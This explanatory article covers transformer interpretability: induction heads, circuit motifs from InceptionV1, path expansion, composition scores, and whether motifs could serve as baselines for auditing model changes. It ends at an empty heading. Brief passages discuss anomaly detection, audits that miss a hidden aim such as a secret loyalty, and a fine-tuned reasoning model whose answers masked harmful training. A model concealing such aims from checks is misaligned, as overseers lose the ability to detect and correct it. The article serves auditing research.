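# Induction heads and circuit motifs in transformers, and what they can show about changes in model behaviour

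## What are circuits, motifs and behavioural baselines?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its central idea is the circuit, a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out a recognisable computation. A motif is an abstract pattern that recurs across many circuits. The best-understood motif in language models is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it.

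Researchers began studying circuits to find out how networks work, but what they learn might also help people monitor language models. Companies often retrain and adjust their models, and the people who rely on a model need to know when it has stopped behaving normally. They can test its answers, and they might also be able to check its circuits, if researchers can recognise the circuits reliably and define what "normal" means.

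### How a language model makes a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a number. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello" is 7592, "world" is 2088 and the exclamation mark is 999. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that later steps can add to and transform.

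Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Each layer contains several attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each token so far a weight and brings in a mixture of their information, mostly from the tokens with the largest weights. In "Maria dropped the glass and it broke", a head at the word "it" might bring in information from "glass". An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector there into a longer one, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry and projects the result back to the original length. Heads and MLPs both add their output to the vector at the current position, and the running sum at each position is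 called the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(logit i) / (sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j)

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

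Loss measures how bad a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the three-token example, the loss is about 0.4 if the likeliest token comes next and about 2.4 if the least likely one does. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component does, to reduce the average loss over a very large body of text.

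### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to also improve its predictions using the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways, and much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from confusing the two measures.

Few-shot accuracy measures how well a model picks up a task from examples. A prompt might list "hot, cold; tall, short; early, late" and then give "big", and the model passes if it answers "small". *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used ten examples per prompt and measured the share of correct answers.

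Token-loss difference measures how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on, without using a specific task. It is the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, so a larger number means that the model benefits more from the preceding text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure with the opposite sign in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and called it the in-context learning score. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 500th token was close to the end of their 512-token texts, and by the 50th a model has enough text to identify the language and the type of document. They report that other positions gave the same conclusions.

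Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference can reflect different abilities. A long document repeats names and phrases, so a model that is good at repeating them will have a lower loss at the 500th token whether or not it can infer a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures depend on different attention heads, and proposed the name "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing them.

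### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour by altering those parts and observing the output. The simplest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present there. Replacing the head's output with zeros leaves the neuron with only "Peace", so the logit falls.

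However, zero has no special meaning inside a network, and replacing an output with zeros can put the later layers into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of texts, is a somewhat better-founded alternative.

Activation patching is more selective. An activation is a value that a component produces while the model runs, and patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model allow it to continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". She proceeds as follows:

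1. She runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer.
2. She runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the output of that layer with the saved one.
3. She compares the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an undisturbed run.
4. She repeats the procedure for the other layers.

If patching a layer makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that layer carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching between them doesn't change those properties. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model represents the language of the prompt.

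Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which ones the behaviour needs, while copying from the normal run into the altered one shows which are enough to restore it. The answers can differ because some models contain backup heads, which take over when the head that usually does a job is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a result in which a backup may make up for about 70% of the loss, making the original head look less important than it is. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the choice of metric and the method of altering the prompt can change the conclusion. Any finding also holds only for the kind of prompt tested, which limits how well a circuit can be used to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere.

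### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The vocabulary of circuits comes from work on images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons by the count of Distill, the online journal that published the essay. A neuron in this network adds up the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on the total if it is positive. The essay makes three claims:

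- **Features** are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, to which a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons responds.
- Weights connect features into **circuits**, and researchers can study these rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the **universality** claim.

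Olah and colleagues called all three of their claims speculative. They compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann published in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues based the case for their own first two claims on detailed examples, three of which also illustrate the idea of a motif.

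Some neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, called curve detectors, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own angle. There is good evidence that they detect curves. When researchers generated images to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated photographs that excited the neuron, its response faded and the detector for the next angle responded more strongly.

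The weights show how the detection works. The layer below contains cruder curve detectors, and the weights from a crude detector to a full one at the same angle form a small grid. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the full detector fires when suitable pieces of curve appear at each point along the arc. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the full detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to this account, and its neurons responded to test curves much as the original network's neurons do. The original network also has many smaller weights leading into the curve detectors that nobody had explained.

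The whole pattern of weights rotates with the curve from one detector to the next, a motif called equivariance. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), meaning that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the output. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to a family of ten curve detectors. Here g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn, and rotating the image by that amount approximately shifts the activity along by one detector.

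A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Neurons at the end respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this motif "unioning over cases". It surprised them because the network could have used a cruder method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

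In a later layer, one neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than reserving a neuron for cars. This motif is called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share them. It works because an n-dimensional space can fit only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

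Superposition makes circuits much harder to understand. It produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), researchers now deal with this mainly by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

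### What makes a pattern a motif

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a circuit motif as "a recurring, abstract pattern found in circuits". The term comes from systems biology, where a motif is a small pattern of connections that recurs in a network, such as the network of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually also require that the pattern occur more often than in a comparable random network.

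Olah and colleagues reported seeing the same patterns repeatedly, but did not count them. Their three examples are also different types of pattern. Unioning over cases is a wiring plan, equivariance is a symmetry among weights, and superposition is a way of storing information. That looseness did no harm in an essay meant to open up a field, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to establish whether a particular model contains a motif, or contains as much of it as it did last month.

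Understanding a motif helps with every circuit in which it appears, so the essay suggests that motifs may in the long run matter more than individual circuits. How far this benefit extends beyond a single model depends on universality, and the essay describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. It reports curve detectors and one other low-level feature in four families of vision model (AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet), but no systematic comparison of circuits. If universality proved mostly false, the essay says, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

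Later work has found no simple answer on universality. *What, Where, and How* (2026) says most research treats universality as a yes-or-no question, and argues for splitting it into parts that can have different answers. For example, the ranking of how much different languages share is the same across the models it compares, but the amount of sharing varies.

### Three kinds of behavioural baseline

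A behavioural baseline is the normal behaviour against which an observer judges deviations. It can come from a reference model, a set of trusted inputs or a written specification.

**A reference model** is often an earlier version of the model being examined. Comparing the two matters because a provider can replace the model behind a product without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an earlier audit then no longer describes the model in use, and that nothing in the audit result reveals this. The reference can also be a group of models from other companies. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a group to establish what behaviour is usual, without assuming that it is correct.

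Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so two tests of a model will differ somewhat even when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Interpreting that rise requires knowing how much two tests of an unchanged model would differ. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the difference should be zero.

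**Trusted inputs** provide a baseline without a second model. The observer collects inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as normal, then checks whether the model handles a new input the same way. Mechanistic anomaly detection takes this approach, flagging an output when the internal process behind it differs from the process on trusted inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a camera watching a diamond in a vault. Normally the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If someone tampers with the camera, a different process may produce an identical picture.

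The approach assumes that behaviour on the trusted inputs is normal, so any fault already present there becomes part of the baseline. Researchers also have no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Erik Jenner and collaborators note in a post on the forum LessWrong.

A **written specification**, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a model ought to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested several OpenAI models against the Model Spec with 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the models tested, graded every answer, including its own, from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute figures, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.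 The tests used everyday requests and left out attempts to trick the model.

Checking a model against its specification can also miss hidden behaviour. Chan observes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a developer is unlikely to publish an objectionable aim, such as a secret loyalty, so a model could follow its published specification closely and still have such an aim.

The choice of baseline can change how an auditor judges a model. GPT-5 Thinking deviates a good deal from GPT-4o, but much of that deviation is an improvement when measured against the Model Spec. A model could also match its predecessor exactly while both violated the specification. An auditor who reports a "deviation" therefore has to say what the model deviated from.

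### What a motif would need in order to serve as a reference point

A specification describes conduct, so testing a model against it means examining the model's answers. With reference models or trusted inputs, an auditor can also compare what happens inside the network. For example, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a catalogue of internal features from a panel of reference models and searched a new model for anything the catalogue could not account for. An auditor might use a motif in a similar way, measuring it in a reference model or on trusted inputs, and then in the suspect model or on the suspect inputs. The comparison would be informative only if the motif were stable, measurable and tied to behaviour.

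Stability means that the motif stays the same when nothing of interest has changed. If harmless retraining routinely alters it, harmless updates will often set off false alarms. Comparing two different models also requires universality, meaning that the motif exists in both and does the same job in both. There is reason for caution in assuming this, because Yin and Steinhardt found that the importance of induction heads for few-shot accuracy, relative to another type of head, changes considerably with model size.

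Researchers also need to be able to measure the motif as a number. It is hard to say how one would score a whole network for unioning over cases. Induction heads are much easier to score, because researchers can give a model repeated random text and record how strongly each head attends to the right token. Even a convenient score needs the checks that Kaplan applies to tests of behaviour: how much two readings of an unchanged model differ, how the score responds to a change of known size, and how large a change could go undetected.

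The link to behaviour is the hardest condition to meet. Ablation and patching can show that a motif contributes to a particular behaviour on particular prompts, but not that every change in the model's behaviour will affect the motif. For example, a model could start regularly giving dangerous advice while the attention heads that copy repeated text kept working as before.

A model's internal readings can shift without a matching change in its answers, as Kaplan found in an experiment that tracked character traits in the activations rather than motifs. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal readings and the answers shifted together as that share rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, the readings also shifted steadily, but the answers looked no worse than those of a model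 trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. Below that share, an auditor would have needed the internal readings to detect the change, but could not have told from them alone whether it mattered. Kaplan settled that question by switching the reasoning off, after which the model's answers worsened in step with the readings.

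## How does the 2021 framework break a transformer into readable parts?

The circuits in InceptionV1 consist of neurons joined by fixed weights, so a researcher who knows what two neurons respond to can interpret the weight between them. Transformers are harder to read this way because an attention head connects different positions in every text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that separates the fixed parts from those that change with the text. In this form, a small model becomes a sum of terms, each linking tokens in the text to logits for the next token. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged that much of the mathematics was already known. They contributed by using it to work out what particular heads do.

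### The simplified models

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They called removing MLPs a dramatic simplification, and explained that they had been much less successful at understanding MLPs than attention heads. Their typical model had 12 heads in each layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

They also made two smaller changes. The first was to leave out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. This loses nothing, because one can move the biases into the weights by giving every vector an extra entry that always equals 1. Some later models, such as Llama and PaLM, have no biases in their attention matrices (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

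The second was to set aside layer normalisation, which brings the residual stream's vector to a standard scale before a layer reads it. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is fixed and can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division rescales the whole vector by an amount that varies with the text, which makes it hard to compare the importance of paths through different layers. In practice the omission may matter little. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from every GPT-2 model, and GPT-2 XL's loss rose by only 0.03.

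### A prediction as a sum

In an attention-only model, the final vector at each position is the vector for the token there plus the outputs of all the heads. The last step, which turns this vector into logits, is linear, so applying it to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Each head therefore makes its own contribution to the logit of every possible next token.

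The usual description of an attention layer hides this. It stacks the results of all the heads, r¹, r² and so on, into one long vector and multiplies that by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head:

W_O · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

The two sides are equal, so the heads in a layer work independently and add their outputs to the residual stream.

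A very small model shows how such a sum can produce an answer. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a symbolic version of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads was always right. In the two-head model, the first head mostly raised the logits of both names, and the second mostly raised the correct name's logit and lowered the other's. Adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the contributions to the wrong name.

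### Where a head attends and what it moves

Let x_j be the residual stream's vector at position j. An attention head computes its output at position i in three steps:

1. It computes a value vector at each position, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. It takes a weighted average of these vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is the attention that position i pays to position j.
3. It multiplies the result by its output matrix, which gives W_O r_i.

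Substituting the first two steps into the third gives

output_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The matrices W_O and W_V appear only as a product, so one can treat them as a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. It determines what the head writes at position i if it attends to position j.

The attention weights come from a separate calculation. The head computes a query at the current position, q_i = W_Q x_i, and a key at each position up to that point, k_j = W_K x_j. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

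score_ij = q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

A softmax over the positions then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Again the two matrices appear only as a product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends. (Models usually also divide the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

In the typical model, W_OV and W_QK are each 768 by 768, but each is the product of two thinner matrices with an inner dimension of 64. A head can therefore read from or write to only 64 independent directions of the residual stream. Running a model with the combined matrices would be very inefficient, and Elhage and colleagues use them only for analysis.

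"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" justifies studying the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second keeps those patterns fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the model's non-linear behaviour comes from how it computes its attention patterns.

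### Path expansion

The simplest transformer has no layers. It turns the current token into a vector with an embedding matrix, W_E, and turns that vector into logits with an unembedding matrix, W_U. The whole model is the product W_U W_E.

Adding one attention layer puts a third factor in the middle:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, just as one would rewrite a(1 + b)c as ac + abc. They call this path expansion:

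T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T is the model, as a function from the tokens of a text to the logits at each position.
- ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix on its left mixes information between positions, and the matrix on its right acts on the vector at each position separately.
- Id is the identity matrix, which here means that nothing moves between positions.
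- A^h is the attention pattern of head h, a table of the weights A_ij.
- Σ_h adds up the terms for all the heads.

For a single position i, the same equation is

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where t_i stands for the token at position i, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else.

Each term is a path from a token to the logits for the current position. The direct path, W_U W_E, starts at the current token and bypasses the attention layer. Every other path starts at some token in the text and passes through one head.

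The attention pattern also depends on the tokens. In a one-layer model,

A^h = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t)

Each head has two large tables that link tokens to tokens. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains an attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, contains how much attending to any token changes the logit of every possible next token.

*Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example*, a post on LessWrong, applies the method to a one-layer model with a single head, trained to output the largest number in a short list. The numbers run from 0 to 63, so the QK and OV tables are small enough to plot. In the QK circuit, larger numbers get higher attention scores. In the OV circuit, each number raises its own logit the most. A reader can therefore tell from the weights, without running the model, that it finds the largest number and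 copies it.

The basic equations leave out each token's position, so the post's plot of the QK circuit made no sense until the model's position vectors were added to the embeddings. Position matters in language models too. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, a few heads attend mainly by position, for example to the current token or the one before it.

### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

The direct path uses only the current token, so it can at most learn bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack", so the entry for that pair in W_U W_E can raise the logit for "Obama" when the current token is "Barack". In a model that also has attention heads, the heads account for some of these patterns, and the direct path helps account for those the heads don't capture.

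A path through a head involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token (the destination), and the next token, whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it as [source]…[destination][out]. In "keep it in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the output is "mind". The QK circuit gives the score for attending from "in" back to "keep", and the OV circuit gives the effect of "keep" on the logit for "mind". The head's contribution is the attention weight multiplied by that effect.

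Searching the tables for large entries reveals many recognisable patterns. One raises the logit of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" appeared earlier, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Others compensate for quirks in how the model divides text into tokens. The name " Ralph" is a single token with a leading space, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

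These tables are far too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the OV circuit of a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a large database. They know what each entry means and how to look it up, but nobody could keep all of it in mind.

### Reading errors from the weights

The tables also exposed a type of mistake that would be puzzling from the outside. A head handles a skip-trigram in two separate parts. For a source token a, a destination b and an output c, its effect has the form

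f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

The first factor is the attention from b to a, and the second is the effect of a on the logit for c, so neither depends on both b and c.

A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". In the made-up example below, attending fully to "keep" would raise the logit of "mind" by 5 and that of "bay" by 4.

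| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The head also wrongly promotes "in bay" and "at mind". In this example it even favours "mind" over "bay" after "at". Changing the attention weights would not help, since they scale both effects equally. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* traces the limitation to the OV circuit, which has information about the source token but not the destination. Other parts of the model can compensate. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", or the model could use one head for each phrase.

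Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in their one-layer models. They thought the model still benefited overall, since the head helps predict two useful phrases and introduces two unlikely errors. They did not measure how much the errors increased the loss, or establish whether larger models make them too.

This was an early case of finding a model's faults by reading its weights, and it is relevant to auditing because the method needed no examples of the model failing. The method did need a baseline, as Chris Olah, one of the framework's authors, pointed out in a comment on another LessWrong post, *One-layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*. In the weights, "keep … in bay" is as valid a skip-trigram as "keep … in mind". Researchers can call it an error only by comparing it with the training text or some other standard for what the model ought to predict.

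### An objection to the skip-trigram description

The post's main argument is that one-layer transformers can do things that no collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams can. Its example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters and must predict whether the fourth is T or F.

No single earlier letter helps. After A, B, C or D, the answer is T half of the time. Adding up the evidence from separate letters doesn't work either. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts that the four letters add to the logit of T relative to F, and let q be the amount from Q. The two strings that end in T require

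a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

while the two that end in F require

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the first pair gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, but adding the second pair gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, which is a contradiction.

A one-layer transformer with two heads can still solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing. If the string starts with A instead, the head attends to C or D, and promotes T for C and F for D. The second head attends to A if A is present, and writes nothing. If the string starts with B, it attends to C or D, and promotes F for C and T for D.

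This works because attention weights add up to 1, so a token with a very high score takes attention away from all the others. The effect of C on the prediction then depends on whether B is also in the text, which a skip-trigram cannot express. Elhage and colleagues had noted in a footnote that the attention pattern is, strictly speaking, a function of all the source tokens up to the current position, because the softmax normalises their scores together. Once the amount of attention a token gets is fixed, that token's effect on the output depends on nothing else.

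Olah replied that he thinks of the example as several skip-trigrams competing for attention, much as proteins compete to bind to one another. He had known about the competition but had not realised it could produce this behaviour. He also said that the paper's claim of independence was about the skip-trigram models in different heads, and that individual skip-trigrams can still interact.

The objection limits what one can predict from the tables. They correctly give the score for each pair of tokens and the effect of attending to each token. But someone who finds a worrying skip-trigram in the weights can't tell from that entry alone whether it will affect the output, because another token in the text may draw attention away. The post's author also reports that some trained one-layer language models fitted the skip-trigram description only moderately well.

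### Testing whether a head copies

Most heads in the one-layer models appeared to spend much of their capacity on copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the logit of that same token. Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to detect this without inspecting billions of entries, and used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if

M v = λ v

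Multiplying v by M scales it by λ and keeps it on the same line. For an OV circuit, v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, a head might have such an eigenvector with positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. Attending to plural words in the text would then make other plural words more likely and singular ones less likely.

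A single number summarises how far the eigenvalues lean towards the positive side:

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The score equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so its score is close to 0. The calculation is quick because a 64-by-64 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the huge OV circuit. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw in the tables.

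Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying because they would be unlikely to arise by chance in such numbers. They aren't proof, because the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be perpendicular to one another. Consider a hypothetical OV circuit for a vocabulary of two tokens:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's logit | +4 | −3 |
| Change in B's logit | +2 | −1 |

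Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet attending to B lowers B's own logit. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but an individual token can still lower its own.

It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens. This information helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

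Two later results suggest that OV circuits reliably indicate what heads do in practice. Olsson and colleagues scored heads in small attention-only models by how much they copied when the models ran, and these scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measure. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a head in GPT-2 small that does the opposite of copying: it lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. In 78% of cases where this head attended strongly to a token in ordinary web text, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. GPT-2 small has MLPs, and the researchers had to include the first one in the OV circuit.

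### How heads in different layers combine

With a second attention layer, heads can use the output of earlier heads. The framework calls this composition and distinguishes three kinds:

- In **Q-composition**, the later head's queries use what an earlier head wrote at the current position. This changes what the later head looks for.
- In **K-composition**, the later head's keys use what an earlier head wrote at the positions being searched. This changes which positions match the query.
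- In **V-composition**, the later head's values use what an earlier head wrote at the position it attends to. This changes the information that the later head moves.

Through K-composition, a head can attend to positions that follow a particular token if an earlier head has recorded the preceding token at each position. Induction heads work this way.

V-composition shows up directly in the path expansion of a two-layer model, which has an extra term for every pair of heads h₁ in the first layer and h₂ in the second:

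(A^h₂ A^h₁) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the pair could attend to the subject of the previous clause. Two layers of 12 heads each give 144 such pairs. Q- and K-composition change the second-layer attention patterns A^h₂ rather than adding terms of this kind, so those patterns no longer depend only on the scores between pairs of tokens.

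To find out which heads compose, the researchers measured how much of what one head writes is picked up by another. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^h₂ W_OV^h₁‖ / (‖W_QK^h₂‖ · ‖W_OV^h₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If h₁ wrote in a single direction and the keys of h₂ read only that direction, the ratio would be 1. If the two directions were perpendicular, it would be 0. For Q-composition one replaces W_QK^h₂ with its transpose, since the query is on the other side of the product, and for V-composition with W_OV^h₂. The researchers then subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape.

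In their two-layer model, the strongest composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, although a later correction to the diagram added some further connections. There was no significant V-composition between individual pairs of heads. Many small effects could still have added up, so they also tested the virtual heads as a group:

1. They ran the model and saved all the attention patterns.
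2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved the heads' outputs and added zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path then contributed to the logits.
3. They ran it a third time with the same patterns and added the outputs saved in the second run. This included every head on its own, but no chains of heads.

The virtual heads contributed little, as measured by the difference in loss between the third run and the full model. The second-layer heads, acting individually, mattered much more. The test gives no information about Q- or K-composition because the attention patterns stayed fixed throughout.

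The composition measure has weaknesses that would matter when comparing two models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) shows that a few directions with large weights can dominate it, and that standard preprocessing to simplify a model's weights can change it substantially. The paper proposes a measure that ignores the size of the weights and uses only the overlap between the directions one head writes in and those another head reads. In a two-layer attention-only model, the new measure clearly picked out the links from two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The original measure gave a high value to only one of those links and relatively high values to many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures gave broadly similar results across all pairs of heads but differed in which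 pairs they ranked highest, and a researcher would investigate those pairs first.

The composition measure is harder to interpret in newer architectures where heads share weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 32 heads, and each group of four shares the same key and value weights. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) computed an unnormalised version of the measure for all 1,024 heads in the model. As expected from their shared weights, heads in the same group had almost identical K- and V-composition with earlier heads, so four high readings within a group are not four independent findings.

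### The cost of leaving out MLPs

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could account for less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs. In larger models, they found some circuits made up only of attention heads and embeddings, and the method still applies to those circuits.

Path expansion stops at an MLP because its neurons are non-linear, but researchers can still expand the paths on either side. The product W_in W_OV W_E, where W_in holds the MLP's input weights, gives the effect of attending to a given token on each neuron. If the MLP is in the last layer, W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron on the logits. This splits the OV circuit into two halves with neurons in between. Researchers have to interpret those neurons separately, and most neurons in language models are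 polysemantic.

Even the simplest part of the framework's account changes when a model has MLPs. In an attention-only model, bigram predictions come mainly from the direct path. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looked for small sets of parameters that reproduce these predictions in ordinary language models. In the set it found for Pythia 1B, 82% of the parameters were in MLPs, with more in the first MLP layer than in any other.

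One way round the obstacle is to build models with a different kind of MLP. A bilinear MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input instead of applying a non-linear function to each neuron. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) shows that path expansion then continues through the MLP, with terms for pairs of paths. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) used such a model to search for skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights involved a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or a colon. This approach doesn't help with models that already have ordinary MLPs, but researchers have since developed attribution graphs for those, which trace how features, including those in MLPs, influence one another on a single prompt.

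## How does an induction head work, step by step?

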